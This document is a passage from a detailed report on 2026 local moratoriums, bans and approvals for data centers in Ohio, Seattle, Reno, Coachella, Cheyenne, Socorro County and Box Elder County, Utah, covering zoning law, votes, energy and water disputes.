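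| Jackson, near Columbus | May 12, unanimous | One year | Stream Data Centers' plan off Rensch Road |
| Weathersfield, Trumbull County | May | Six months, extended by six in September | Bitdeer's land on Belmont Avenue |
| Howland, Trumbull County | June 10 | Six months, extended in November | None known |

Pierce Township's trustees extended their pause on September 9, a week after a San Francisco company, Crane, presented a plan for a data center near the closed Beckjord power plant. Closed power plants are attractive sites because they already have heavy transmission lines nearby. "We are not considering a data center," board chair Allen Freeman told a packed room (WVXU, *Pierce Township extends data center moratorium*, 2026). In November the trustees voted unanimously to have the zoning commission write a ban on data centers and nuclear power (Halloran, *Data centers, nuclear power on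 their way to being banned*, 2026).

Weathersfield's dispute was partly about annexation. Whitetail Creek LLC, a subsidiary of the Singapore company Bitdeer, had bought property there and approached the neighboring city of Niles about annexing it. Niles dropped the idea on April 20 after residents objected. Weathersfield's trustees adopted their moratorium anyway, and residents told the trustees that they still feared annexation and the loss of property taxes, according to the Tribune Chronicle (2026).

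Howland's trustees approved a moratorium without hearing from any developer. "Normally we don't do moratoriums, because usually we're ahead of the game," trustee Matthew Vansuch said in Tribune Chronicle's *Howland OKs data center moratorium* (2026). The township's planned rules cover electrical demand and noise. The zoning commission had not finished its research by November, when the trustees extended the pause, according to Tribune Chronicle's *Howland extends data center moratorium* (2026).

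### What power a township has

Ohio's constitution gives cities and villages home rule, but townships have only the zoning power that state law grants them. Development Docket's *How Twenty-Plus Ohio Communities Wrote Their Own Data-Center Rules* (2026) explains that a township amending its zoning must follow section 519.12 of the state code, as Montgomery did. Voters then have 30 days to demand a referendum by gathering signatures equal to 35 percent of the votes cast locally in the last election for governor.

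"Megaprojects", which the state defines by investment and jobs, are an exception. A zoning amendment related to a megaproject's land takes effect immediately, and residents can't petition for a vote on it. A very large data center might qualify, in which case trustees who favored it could rezone land for it without risking a referendum.

Many townships instead adopted their pauses by simple resolutions that took effect at once. Mahoning Matters reported that the Ohio Attorney General's Office allows trustees to impose temporary moratoriums. That position supports the townships but doesn't bind a court. In October the Ohio Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Lordstown could stop considering a data center's site plan after adopting a moratorium, according to the Marietta Times' *Ohio Supreme Court* (2026). Lordstown is a village with home rule, so a developer could still argue that a township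 lacks the same power.

A permanent ban by a township is riskier than a moratorium. Cantwell (2026) reported in *Hubbard Township OKs moratorium on data centers* that in February, Trumbull County's planners would not recommend a ban to Hubbard Township without a legal review, so trustee Jason Tedrow wrote a one-year moratorium instead. Phil Pegg, a trustee in nearby Vienna Township, told WOUB that "we can't just ban an industry". His township was considering limits on noise and megawatts.

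### Townships without zoning

Sprigg Township, in Adams County, declared a 12-month moratorium around the start of March 2026, when a developer wanted to build near the former Stuart power plant. The developer expected to use 31 times as much energy as the rest of the county combined, according to Development Docket. Bommarito's inventory describes the moratorium as "voluntary", probably because the township has never adopted zoning and so has no zoning permits to withhold.

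Voters gave Sprigg zoning power on November 3. DeLancey (2026) reported in *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting* that residents asked the trustees on November 30 to use that power for a data center moratorium, and that the trustees declined after heated comments.

Zoning had long been unpopular in Scioto Township, Jackson County. That changed when landowners received offers from a data center developer, and by May a new zoning commission was at work (Pirani, 2026, *Facing a proposed data center, a township in Jackson County moves forward*). Writing a code and getting voters to approve it takes months, and a developer that starts building before then may be able to continue.

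County governments can fill only part of this gap. Richland County's commissioners opposed a data center plan but had no power to impose a countywide pause. Butler County, north of Cincinnati, was able to pause data center development in six townships in June because it already controlled their zoning, according to WYSU's *Butler County Commissioners approve short-term data center moratorium* (2026). In Athens County, Athens Township adopted a one-year pause in July, but the proposed site extended into Dover Township, where more than 100 acres have no zoning, the Athens County Independent reported.

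### Power plants on the site

Section 519.211 of the state code exempts public utilities' buildings from township zoning. A data center company that builds a gas plant for its own servers would probably not qualify, because Ohio courts expect a public utility to offer its service to the public.

Under Ohio's power plant siting law, the Ohio Power Siting Board approves plants of 50 MW or more, and a township can't require its own permit for a plant that the board has certified. A township could therefore lose control over a large on-site plant but still refuse the data center. Smaller plants generally remain subject to local zoning unless a utility owns them.

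The state board's authority over power plants larger than 50 MW weakens the broader Ohio pauses. Monroe Township, also in Adams County, paused small modular nuclear reactors along with data centers for 12 months, according to Food & Water Watch's *Monroe Township, OH Unanimously Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Many such reactors would exceed 50 MW, so the township's zoning would have little force against any that the state board approved.

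### Grove City and Cleveland

A city that annexes township land can replace the township's zoning with its own, so a township pause offers limited protection if the neighboring city wants a data center. In August, Madison and St. Clair townships in Butler County rejected the city of Trenton's attempt to annex hundreds of acres for an Amazon Web Services campus. The president of Madison's trustees argued that the annexation would create hard-to-serve islands of township land, according to WYSU's *Madison, St. Clair townships reject Trenton's effort to annex land* (2026).

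Stream Data Centers, a Texas company, wanted a site that straddles Jackson and Pleasant townships, Development Docket's *Daily Brief* (2026) reported, and both townships paused data centers. Grove City, south of Columbus, followed them with a one-year moratorium, which its council passed 6–1 on June 1, according to *Data Center Moratoriums And Siting Rules* (2026), a digest of news reports. The council also created a task force and planned a six-month study. As of early May, Stream had not submitted an application to the city.

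In Cleveland, council member Charles Slife proposed a one-year pause in late April. He cited long power outages and residents who depend on electricity for medical equipment (WYSU's *No more data centers in Cleveland?* (2026)). A week later, Lakeland Equity Group applied to build the city's largest proposed data center, a $1.6 billion, 150 MW facility in the Slavic Village neighborhood. By May 14, the city had rejected the application under its existing rules because it was incomplete and failed zoning review, which blocked the project at least for a time.

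In late June a council committee cut Slife's pause to three months, according to Axios' *Cleveland pumps the brakes on data centers* (2026). Signal Cleveland reported that the pause applies to stand-alone data centers and expansions, but not to companies' in-house server rooms. It could therefore also delay a project by H5, a data center operator with a site in the city. The full council approved the pause by late September, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). The council can extend it, or end it early if the new rules are ready.

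### How to recognize a data center application

Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, published recommendations in May for the cities and villages making these decisions. The guide covers economic development, land use and energy, among other subjects (Cuyahoga County, 2026). Local governments decide whether to follow it.

The guide also lists signs that a vague application may be for a data center (summarized in Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*). The developer may describe the project only as "light industrial" or a "technology park", apply through a limited liability company and want a large parcel. It may also contact economic development groups early and need a lot of electricity and water. The county provides questions for officials to ask before they proceed.

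Most of these signs also fit an ordinary warehouse or factory, so none is proof. The most useful sign is a request for tens of megawatts, which a warehouse rarely needs. Recent Ohio cases support the advice about company names. Residents couldn't tell from the name Whitetail Creek LLC that Bitdeer was involved, and in Mount Orab, a village east of Cincinnati, elected officials signed nondisclosure agreements over a 1,200-acre site linked to DB STU LLC. Asking who owns the company and who will use the building could have reduced some of the suspicion in both communities.

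### The case against the pauses

The Greater Cleveland Partnership, the region's chamber of commerce, asked local governments to judge each project on its merits instead of blocking them all, according to News 5 Cleveland's *More Northeast Ohio communities are blocking data centers*. Business and labor groups backed the appeal, and building trades have a direct interest in the construction work.

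Case-by-case review is a reasonable alternative to a pause where the zoning code provides for it. Cincinnati's code had treated data centers as "indoor storage", which several districts allowed. The city council kept accepting applications but required an extra Planning Commission review through the end of 2026. This comes close to what the Partnership wants, though a township with few staff may find a pause easier to manage.

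The industry also disputes the claim that data centers raise everyone's bills. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told WYSU (2026) that large users spread the grid's fixed costs over more electricity sales and so put "downward pressure on rates for all". The effect on rates depends on whether data centers pay for the new equipment they require.

In *Central Ohio Township Places Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025), the Ohio Manufacturers' Association objected to Jerome Township's pause as part of a growing "vilification" of the industry. WOUB, citing the Columbus Dispatch, reported that Jerome still approved data center permits after its moratorium began.

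## Western cities: Seattle, Reno, Coachella and Cheyenne

Three Western cities paused new data centers in early June 2026: Reno on June 1, Coachella on June 4 and Seattle on June 9. Cheyenne, Wyoming, rejected a pause on May 26.

### Seattle's emergency ordinance

In April 2026, news broke that four companies had approached Seattle City Light, the city-owned electric utility, about building five large data centers. Together they could draw up to 369 MW, enough for about 300,000 homes, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. The city uses about 1,100 MW on average. Two of the companies soon withdrew, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported. The Urbanist, a local news site, reported that two of the remaining projects would be in Seattle's SoDo neighborhood and one in Tukwila, a separate city where Seattle's zoning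 doesn't apply.

A bill to regulate data centers statewide failed in March, so Seattle acted on its own. Council members introduced a one-year moratorium on May 19 and passed it 9–0 on June 9, and Mayor Katie Wilson signed it on June 11, according to the Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 127447* (2026).

Washington law lets a council adopt a moratorium before holding a public hearing, as long as the hearing takes place within 60 days. The moratorium can last six months, or up to a year if the city has a work plan for related studies, according to the Washington State Legislature's statute. The Seattle council's announcement mentioned one possible six-month extension. But the moratorium itself, City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026), allows "one or more", so the pause could last much longer than 18 months if the council keeps renewing it.

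Seattle also declared an emergency under its own charter. The declaration required a three-quarters vote, or seven of the nine council members, and let the moratorium take effect as soon as the mayor signed it. But members had announced their plan in early May, about a month before the vote, which gave developers time to apply.

Digital Realty, a Texas company that rents data center space to other firms, filed plans for a downtown site 11 days before the vote. It wants to replace a former Bed Bath & Beyond store with a six-story building with a data center on four floors, according to GeekWire's *Data center operator reveals plans for downtown Seattle facility*. Krieg (2026), in *Seattle's Historic Moratorium Didn't Stop This Data Center*, reported in October that the project could go ahead, as could a nine-story data center in SoDo. Together they would add nearly 100 MW to the city's peak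 demand of about 2,000 MW. The climate group 350 Seattle was asking the city to require more environmental review of the downtown project, which could delay it.

### What Seattle's pause covers

The moratorium applies to data centers with a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA). A 20 MVA connection supplies at most 20 MW, so the threshold is about twice Baltimore's. The roughly 30 smaller data centers already in Seattle can each expand by up to 20 MVA. If they all expanded by that much, they would add about 600 MVA, far more than the five proposals that alarmed residents in April. That is unlikely, because the existing sites are all downtown and probably have little room to grow.

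Council member Eddie Lin, the main sponsor, explained the exemption by saying that the city's smaller data centers serve 911 call centers, hospitals and cancer research.

More than 50 people testified on June 9, and none spoke in favor of data centers, according to GeekWire's *This is Seattle's position on AI*. Many wanted a permanent ban. Members of an Amazon employees' climate group asked for renewable energy requirements and labor protections. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft has a data center in Seattle, so the pause mainly affects developers such as Digital Realty.

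*Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), an opinion article in The Seattle Times, dismissed the vote as "symbolic politics". The two projects that got in early partly support that criticism. But companies had made serious inquiries about power for large data centers, and any that had not applied for a site in the city by June 11 now have to wait.

The ordinance sets deadlines for city departments. City Light had until July 1 to propose electricity rates that would keep data centers' costs off other customers, and the water utility had until October 30 to do the same for water. A plan for community benefits is due by February 1, 2027, and its drafters must consider noise and heat limits, labor standards and contributions to needs such as affordable housing. Planners are to send zoning rules to the council in January for a vote by March. They must consider minimum distances between data centers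 and different treatment for large and small ones. The pause expires in June 2027, which leaves the council about three months if the work runs late.

The council held the required hearing on July 15. Speakers strongly opposed new AI data centers, and the city was weighing whether to renew the pause, adopt permanent rules or ban such centers, according to KIRO 7's *'Ban data centers entirely'* (2026).

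The moratorium was still in force in early December. On November 30, Governor Bob Ferguson announced a plan to regulate large data centers and end what he called essentially their last state tax break. He did not support a statewide moratorium, although a coalition of environmental and economic justice groups wanted a three-year one (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*). Seattle may therefore have to fit its zoning rules to a state law that the legislature is still debating.

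### Reno's pause to August 2027

Every new data center in Reno, Nevada, already needs a conditional use permit, so the city could have refused projects it didn't want. But in the 18 months before the June vote, officials approved data centers for Colovore, Oppidan and Centra, according to The Nevada Independent's *Reno extends its data center moratorium into 2027. Here's what happens next*. One of the three, under construction near downtown, was especially controversial. All three are smaller than others in the state, but one is expected to use as much electricity in a year as 11,000 to 26,000 homes.

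These approvals probably explain why residents wanted a pause. They had seen that case-by-case review did not guarantee the result they wanted, and the city council had only begun writing standards specific to data centers on April 22.

In mid-May the Reno City Council voted 6–1 for a 30-day moratorium, which city rules required as a first step. On June 1 it voted 6–1 to extend the moratorium through August 31, 2027, after a nine-hour meeting with more than five hours of public comment. Council member Kathleen Taylor cast the only no vote both times, 2 News reported. KUNR's *Reno City Council extends data center moratorium into 2027* (2026) called Reno the first city in Nevada to take this step.

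The original proposal was a pause of about six months. Council member Devon Reese asked for the later date so that the city could gather more input and see what the state legislature did in its session from February to June 2027. "Government is very bad at moving quickly," he said. His colleague Brandi Anderson thought this gave up leadership to the legislature. Waiting makes sense for tax breaks, which the state controls, but Reno can write its own noise rules without waiting.

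Some critics thought the vote was political. Solis reports in *Reno City Council extends data center moratorium* that two council members were running in a nine-way mayoral primary the following week.

Staff told the council they would study about a dozen subjects, including water, energy, noise, air quality, fire and building safety, and agreements for developers to provide community benefits. Residents and council members also suggested different rules for different sizes of data center, independent audits, new fees, a citizens' advisory board, a larger role for tribes and research into a ban. Council member Naomi Duerr said she had 30 issues.

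According to the City of Reno's *Data Center Text Amendment and Moratorium*, the regional planning agency is leading the public consultation and will write a report with recommendations, which Reno expects to use in drafting its rules. The city is not accepting permit applications for data centers in the meantime. Its six existing data centers can keep operating, and the three recently approved projects already have their permits. As of December 2026, the pause has almost nine months left, but it will end sooner if the council adopts adequate rules.

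### Coachella cancels its own project

Coachella, a desert city in Southern California, stopped a data center project it had helped create. The city approved a municipal electric utility in 2019 and in February 2026 signed an agreement with the developer Stronghold Power Systems to build and operate the utility's electrical infrastructure. Stronghold separately planned the Coachella Valley Technology Campus, a group of six data centers that would have been the utility's main customer.

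The campus would have covered about 240 acres, according to the city's staff report, *Urgency Ordinance Establishing a Temporary (45-Day) Moratorium on Data Center Development* (Bogard and Guiboa, 2026). Local public radio reported 450 acres. The city had already rejected Stronghold's first application as incomplete, partly because it contained no environmental documents.

Residents spoke against data centers for nearly six hours at a council meeting on May 27. On June 4 the council unanimously adopted a 45-day moratorium and ended the agreement with Stronghold, MyNewsLA reported. The council also told staff to draft a permanent ban. City officials acknowledged that ending the agreement would probably lead to a lawsuit at taxpayers' expense, according to the PS Tribune (2026).

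### How a California urgency ordinance works

Section 65858 of California's Government Code lets a city immediately halt a land use that might conflict with new zoning rules it is studying. The council must first find that there is "a current and immediate threat to the public health, safety ..." and that approving more permits would result in that threat. Four-fifths of the council must vote yes, so two members of a five-member council like Coachella's can block the measure.

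The first ordinance lasts 45 days. At least ten days before it expires, the city must issue a written report on what it has done about the problem. After public notice and a hearing, the council can extend the pause only twice, first by 10 months and 15 days and then by one year. Each extension needs another four-fifths vote. The longest possible pause is about two years, whereas Washington's law sets no limit on renewals.

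The required finding of an immediate threat is the part of Coachella's moratorium most open to legal challenge. The city had no complete application to consider on June 4, and its *Urgency Ordinance No. 1229* states that it is "not known" whether the local grid could handle several large data centers. The council's best argument was that a developer could apply at any time and gain vested rights under the old rules. A judge might find that too speculative to count as an immediate threat, and a lawsuit over Imperial County's pause raises the same issue.

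Other California cities used the procedure that spring. Oakley, near San Francisco, extended its pause by 10 months and 15 days in May, and El Monte, near Los Angeles, adopted a 45-day pause. Indio, Desert Hot Springs and the city of Imperial also paused data centers in June, KESQ reported.

### From Coachella's pause to a ban

Coachella's council voted unanimously on July 8 to extend the moratorium by the full 10 months and 15 days, according to KVCR News' *Coachella extends data center moratorium as city moves toward possible ban* (2026). On August 12, the council unanimously approved an ordinance banning data centers in every zone. "We're fixing what we created," Mayor Frank Figueroa said before the vote, according to The Riverside Record.

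As in New Jersey, the ban is ordinary zoning and needs no proof of an emergency. Staff justified it partly by saying that data centers take up industrial land and provide relatively few permanent jobs. The ban is also more carefully written than the moratorium. It exempts server rooms that serve another permitted business on the site, whereas the moratorium's definition had no size threshold and specifically included "small data storage facilities".

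The ordinance was due back for final adoption later in August and would take effect 30 days after that. Even if the final vote was delayed, the moratorium would keep data centers out until about the start of June 2027. Figueroa also asked staff to look into putting the ban on the ballot, so that a future council could not simply repeal it.

### Cheyenne votes no

Cheyenne has had data centers for about 14 years, and by one estimate developers were discussing as many as 70 more in spring 2026. Councilman Mark Moody proposed a 12-month moratorium that would have exempted existing data centers and those already under construction, according to KGAB's *Online Poll*. During that time, city staff would have studied data centers' effects on the environment, electricity rates, the power grid and water, and any other effects on residents' health, safety and welfare.

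The council rejected the proposal on May 26 after hours of public comment. Moody cast the only yes vote. *Full Speed Ahead For Cheyenne Data Centers As Council Rejects Moratorium* (Meadows, 2026) gives the result as 9–1, but WyoFile's *Cheyenne rejects moratorium on data centers* and two other outlets reported 8–1. A National League of Cities tracker lists Cheyenne among the few places where a moratorium failed, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).

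About half the speakers opposed the pause, in sharp contrast to Seattle. Many were union workers. Matthew Miles, a pipefitter, said he and other local workers had been working in another state until construction of a Meta data center brought them home. A Microsoft employee who grew up in Cheyenne said his job had allowed him to move back. One supporter of the pause called the construction workers "transient residents" who would leave when the projects ended. Work at any one site does end, but a city that keeps approving data centers can keep the same crews employed for years.

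Supporters said residents weren't getting answers about what was coming. Moody told the council that he was not against data centers but wondered how Cheyenne could expand if they surrounded it.

Several council members replied that the city already knew enough. Mark Rinne asked why taxpayers should fund a study when Cheyenne had its own experience to draw on. Mayor Patrick Collins has told state lawmakers that data centers use 1.48 percent of the city's water, and that projects already planned would raise this to 3 percent. Those figures are a good answer to concerns about water for the planned projects, but they are little help in judging the effects of a further 40 to 70 data centers, or the demand for electricity. WyoFile reported that current plans in the region could require two or three times as much power as all of Wyoming uses.

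The council also doubted that a pause was practical. KGAB quoted petition organizer Heather Madrid as saying that members thought city staff lacked the capacity for the study. *Cheyenne Residents Push For 12-Month Moratorium On Data Centers* (Jean, 2026) reports that one member had warned earlier that a moratorium might not be legally sound. The strongest reason was probably economic. Cheyenne has spent years attracting data centers, and Collins said a moratorium or ban was "not our way".

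Some members who voted no still wanted more from the companies. Councilman Larry Wolfe called the contributions from Microsoft and other developers "chump change". The city could bargain because developers wanted it to annex their land, which required a council vote. In June the council approved a 3,500-acre annexation for Microsoft without the $50 million community benefits agreement that Wolfe had sought.

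On September 28 the council voted 8–2 to annex another 1,260 acres for a data center planned by Skybox Data Centers and ViaWest Group. Wolfe joined Moody in voting no, according to *Data Center Critics Angry As Cheyenne Council OKs Another Data Center Annexation* (Jackson, 2026). The developers had offered a written "commitment to the Cheyenne community", the first from any data center project there, but Wolfe objected that it mostly listed things they already planned to do. By then Cheyenne had ten data centers operating, five under construction and nine in development.

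Opponents tried to force a public vote on the Microsoft annexation, but their petition fell about 900 signatures short of the required 2,700, according to *Petition challenging Cheyenne's Microsoft data center fails* (Davis, 2026). 101.9 KING FM's *Cheyenne's proposed data center regulations aim to manage noise levels* reported that in early November the planning commission sent the council proposed rules on data centers' noise, water use and electricity generation. The city is writing rules much as it would have during a moratorium, but the land for two more campuses is already inside city limits.

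## Two very large rural proposals: Socorro County and Box Elder County

Socorro County, New Mexico, had no zoning in spring 2026, and neither did large parts of Box Elder County, Utah. Developers wanted to build much larger projects in both counties than Microsoft planned in Lowell or Cheyenne.

| | Socorro County, New Mexico | Box Elder County, Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Green Data | O'Leary Digital, with a state authority |
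| Site | 10,000 acres of university land | 40,000 acres, later cut by about half |
| Planned power | Solar array | Gas plant, 9,000 MW at first, later 7,500 MW |
| County vote on the project | None | Approved May 4 |
| County moratorium | One year, from June 9 | 180 days, from June, with the project exempt |
| Project in December 2026 | Shelved | Waiting for state permits |

### Green Data's plan for Socorro County

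Socorro County, New Mexico, is more than four times the size of Rhode Island but has about 16,000 residents. In March 2026 Jason Bak, chief executive of the Canadian company Green Data, proposed building "the largest data center in the state" in the county, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Socorro County Officials in New Mexico Agree to Vote on Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The land belongs to New Mexico Tech, a public university that was to partner with the company.

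Solar farms need roughly 5 to 10 acres per megawatt, so most of the site was probably for panels. The panels could not power a data center at night without batteries or another source. One idea for the water supply was to extract moisture from the desert air. Opponents asked for evidence that this worked outside a laboratory, and suspected that the project would end up using local water.

Socorro County Concerned Citizens, a residents' group, also cited risks to energy systems, cultural resources and public health. Others doubted that a data center would bring many local jobs. Secrecy also caused some distrust. The New Mexico Environmental Law Center had filed a transparency lawsuit over a 2025 closed-door meeting, Broadband Breakfast reported. A petition against the project gathered more than 4,000 signatures, equal to a quarter of the county's population, though some signers may have lived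 elsewhere.

In March, Bak told the local electric cooperative, "We don't enter into a community unless we're wanted." By the time of a town hall meeting on May 6, he had reason to doubt that the community wanted him.

### Socorro's one-year pause

On May 12 the Socorro County commissioners voted unanimously, without discussion, to begin considering a moratorium (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico county officials approve process to consider data center moratorium*). Two weeks later US Representative Gabe Vasquez, a Democrat, urged them to adopt it.

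Paterson reported in *The Battle of Socorro (New Mexico) and the Futures of People and Data Centers* that New Mexico Tech's president, Michael Jackson, announced on June 2 that the university was shelving the project. The commissioners unanimously adopted the moratorium a week later. It bars data centers and related infrastructure from unincorporated county land for a year and sets up an advisory committee of residents and experts to recommend rules, according to KANW's *New Mexico county adopts yearlong data center moratorium* (2026). The residents' group had asked instead for a pause lasting until the county had enforceable rules.

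Those rules may be hard to pass because Socorro's farmers and ranchers have long opposed zoning. The committee may have to propose land-use controls that the county has never accepted. It is also uncertain whether a county moratorium would bind a state university on its own land, but the university's decision meant nobody had to test this.

Green Data may not have been able to build the project anyway. The news site Source NM found that neither Bak nor his company had ever successfully built a data center, according to KANW's *Santa Fe County becomes latest New Mexico community to adopt data center moratorium* (2026).

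Bak also pitched a data center at Spaceport America, a launch site in neighboring Sierra County. On July 21 the county's commissioners unanimously adopted an 18-month moratorium. D'Ammassa (2026) called the vote a surprise in *Sierra County Commissioners pass 18-month data center ban*. States Newsroom reported that the spaceport had not signed a lease or development agreement with Green Data. The spaceport is on state trust land, and the State Land Office said it needed to work out how the moratorium affected the proposal.

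Santa Fe County's moratorium, adopted around the start of July, applies to data centers of 1 MW or more. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 MW, but commissioners worried that a developer would build a 99 MW facility.

*New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (Gentin and Bates, 2026) reports that by December, state lawmakers were drafting a statewide moratorium for the session that begins in January 2027. A state law could cover land that counties may not control.

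### The Stratos project and the state authority behind it

Box Elder County has about 60,000 residents and lies in the northwest corner of Utah, beside the Great Salt Lake. Kevin O'Leary, an investor on the television show *Shark Tank*, wants to build a data center campus called Stratos in the county's remote Hansel Valley. The original plan covered 40,000 acres (about 62 square miles). It would have cost $100 billion and needed 9 gigawatts, more electricity than all of Utah uses, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in Fortune.

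The campus would generate its own power by burning natural gas from a pipeline that crosses the land. Its water would come from a ranch that now uses it for irrigation.

O'Leary's partner is the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state body that serves the military and promotes economic development. MIDA is better known in Utah for its work on a ski resort, according to KPCW's *MIDA, ‘Shark Tank’ Kevin O’Leary announce new data center project area* (2026). According to FOX 13 News, its board is made up of eight men, all legislators, state officials or lobbyists, and the governor and Republican legislators appointed them.

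In a press release carried by Utah Business (2026), an official at Hill Air Force Base called the project a step toward stronger energy and data infrastructure for national defense. O'Leary argued that the United States had to keep up with China's construction of power plants and data centers.

MIDA can put private land into a "project area" if the landowners ask and the county consents. MIDA and the county then sign a contract that sets out who provides services and how the two share the revenue. This process took the main decision out of ordinary zoning, where a planning commission would have reviewed the project first.

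### Forty days to a vote

The commissioners say they learned of Stratos from MIDA on March 25. They had two meetings about it before the public knew, according to *County commissioners had two meetings about Stratos data center before public was told* (Carlisle, 2026). They held their first public meeting on the project on April 22, and MIDA approved its part two days later.

The commissioners postponed their vote by a week because the crowd was too large for their chambers. On May 4 they met at the county fairgrounds, where hundreds of people shouted over the speakers. The three commissioners left the room, continued the meeting by video and unanimously approved two resolutions for the project. One gave the county's consent to the project area, and the other approved the contract with MIDA.

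Box Elder County expected $5.4 million a year at first and $108 million a year in the long term, according to KSL's *Box Elder County officials rebuff effort to force ballot questions*. The larger figure, about $1,800 per resident, depends on O'Leary finding the customers and money to build most of the campus.

Commissioner Lee Perry later said that he and his colleagues had little power to block Stratos, because the county had no data center rules and much of its land was unzoned. Without zoning, the county might have struggled to stop the landowners from building on their own. But MIDA still needed the county's consent, and the commissioners could have withheld it or taken longer to decide.

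### The referendum and the lawsuits

Residents formed a group called Box Elder Accountability Referendum and applied to put both resolutions to a public vote. County attorney Stephen Hadfield rejected the applications on May 28, KUER (2026) reported. Utah voters can challenge legislative acts, which create new law, but not administrative acts, which carry out existing law. Hadfield found both resolutions were administrative. The county also said its consent was irrevocable under state law.

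The group sued on June 3. O'Leary's company and the county asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to KSL's *O'Leary Digital, Box Elder County press court to dismiss data center foes' lawsuit*. Their argument seems stronger for the contract, which applies to one project, than for the consent. The law let the commissioners decide whether to place a huge area under a state authority, which looks more like a policy choice than routine administration. *A fight over one word* (Banta, 2026) reports that the case was still pending in mid-September, and there is no public sign of a ruling by early December.

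In a second lawsuit, also filed on June 3, the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and five residents argue that the state constitution never authorized an unelected body to hold MIDA's powers. In *Better Utah Takes Legal Action Against MIDA* (2026), the group says MIDA would permanently control land use, taxation, health and safety in the project area, and voters could do nothing about it. A victory could cancel the approvals, whereas winning the referendum case would only let residents try to put them on the ballot.

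### Half the land, most of the power

On June 4 O'Leary agreed to halve the project's size. Stuart Adams, the state senate president, had demanded the reduction, although he had voted for the project as chair of MIDA's board, States Newsroom reported.

In October the developers filed a water application that describes 11 clusters of data center buildings and a 7.5-gigawatt gas plant, according to KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center*. The planned land area had fallen by half since May, but the generating capacity by only about a sixth.

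In June the county adopted a 180-day moratorium on new data centers but exempted Stratos. Perry and fellow commissioner Boyd Bingham lost the Republican primary on June 23. Adams also lost his Republican primary that day, according to KSL's *Data center fallout upends Utah politics, ousting Senate president* (2026).

In July, O'Leary said design work was "full steam ahead", according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Designing the Box Elder County data center is ‘full steam ahead’* (2026). MIDA said it had paused its own work until the developers requested permits. The developers must monitor the air for a year before they can apply for an air quality permit.

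On December 2 the outgoing commissioners banned large data centers on the county's unincorporated land and zoned the areas that had no zoning. A data center can still seek approval if it needs less than 10 MW and consumes less than 10 acre-feet of water (about 3.26 million gallons) a year. Stratos would need about 750 times the power limit, but the ban does not apply to it, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*.

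Perry said future developers "won't be able to just circumvent the system." That is true of developers who come to the county directly, but if MIDA proposed another project area, the county's best protection would probably be to refuse consent.

### Reason's case against the backlash

Three days after the Box Elder vote, the libertarian magazine Reason published *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026). The article uses Stratos as its main example and argues that the anger at data centers is out of proportion to the harm.

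The article bases its argument on property rights. It quotes Commissioner Tyler Vincent, who said before the vote that people "can do what they would like to do with their property", and criticizes officials elsewhere for giving up this principle to please protesters.

Reason also reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of 20 projects in the first quarter of 2026, twice the previous quarterly record. But a technology advocacy group counted 2,788 data centers in development, enough to increase the national total by 67 percent. Reason concludes that cancellations are rising because developers are proposing and building more data centers.

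The Reason article's main premise is that data centers do little harm to their neighbors. It says they produce few emissions, make little noise, and add little traffic because their staffs are small. It compares their water use to an office building's and finds little evidence that they have raised electricity bills nationally. Because Stratos would generate its own power and buy existing water rights, Reason sees it as proof that even a huge campus can have few effects on the people nearby. The article attributes the opposition to a general dislike of nearby development and a fear of technology.

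The property-rights argument is strongest where an owner wants to build on private land without public help. It is weaker for Stratos, because the commissioners were voting on whether to put the land under a state authority and share the revenue. It is weaker still in Socorro, where the land belonged to a public university and residents had a fair claim to a say in its use.

The growth figures show that protests had not stopped the industry, but they are little evidence of whether the protesters were right. The count of projects in development probably includes many that nobody will build. Thompson (2026), who writes about land issues in the West, suspects that many of the largest proposals are "speculative pipe dreams". Green Data's may have been one. He took Stratos more seriously because the state backed it.

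### Emissions and jobs

Reason's claim about low emissions does not fit a campus with its own gas plant. A modern gas plant emits roughly 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so 7.5 gigawatts running all year would emit about 26 million tons. Utah's energy use emits roughly 60 million tons a year. reallyducksoup's *Stratos Data Center Gets Initial Approval* (2026) quotes a news headline warning of a 50 percent increase in the state's carbon emissions. That figure is plausible for the original 9-gigawatt plan. The on-site plant may protect other customers' electricity bills, as Reason argues, but it also moves the pollution to Box Elder County.

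A state official told The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) that the developers would have to show they were using the best available pollution controls. These controls mainly reduce smog-forming gases and other local pollutants, and do much less to reduce carbon dioxide.

The water application for Stratos lists 4,850 employees, so the claim about small staffs does not fit this project either. If the figure is realistic, Stratos would bring heavy traffic to a remote valley and far more permanent jobs than data centers usually do.

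### Water and the Great Salt Lake

The Great Salt Lake is shrinking, and many residents saw the project as a threat to it. The developers first asked to transfer 1,900 acre-feet of water a year from the ranch. Residents paid $15 each to file objections, according to Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026). They had filed thousands by early May, when the company withdrew the application. The state engineer therefore never considered the objections, according to Cabrera's *Company withdraws its bid for data center water* (2026).

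The October application replaced it. Stratos would divert up to 1,712 acre-feet a year and consume about 987, mostly to cool the buildings and generate power. Five environmental groups filed a formal protest on December 1, according to KSL's *Environmental groups file challenge to Stratos data center water-use application*. They argue that the water is connected to the lake, so the project would take water the lake needs.

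Paul Palandjian, chief executive of O'Leary Digital, replied that the project would consume about as much water as a golf course in southern Utah, which is less than the ranch consumes now. A 2.5-mile pipeline would carry the rest closer to the lake. If Stratos took its full allowance, that would be about 725 acre-feet a year. The company has promised to publish its meter readings.

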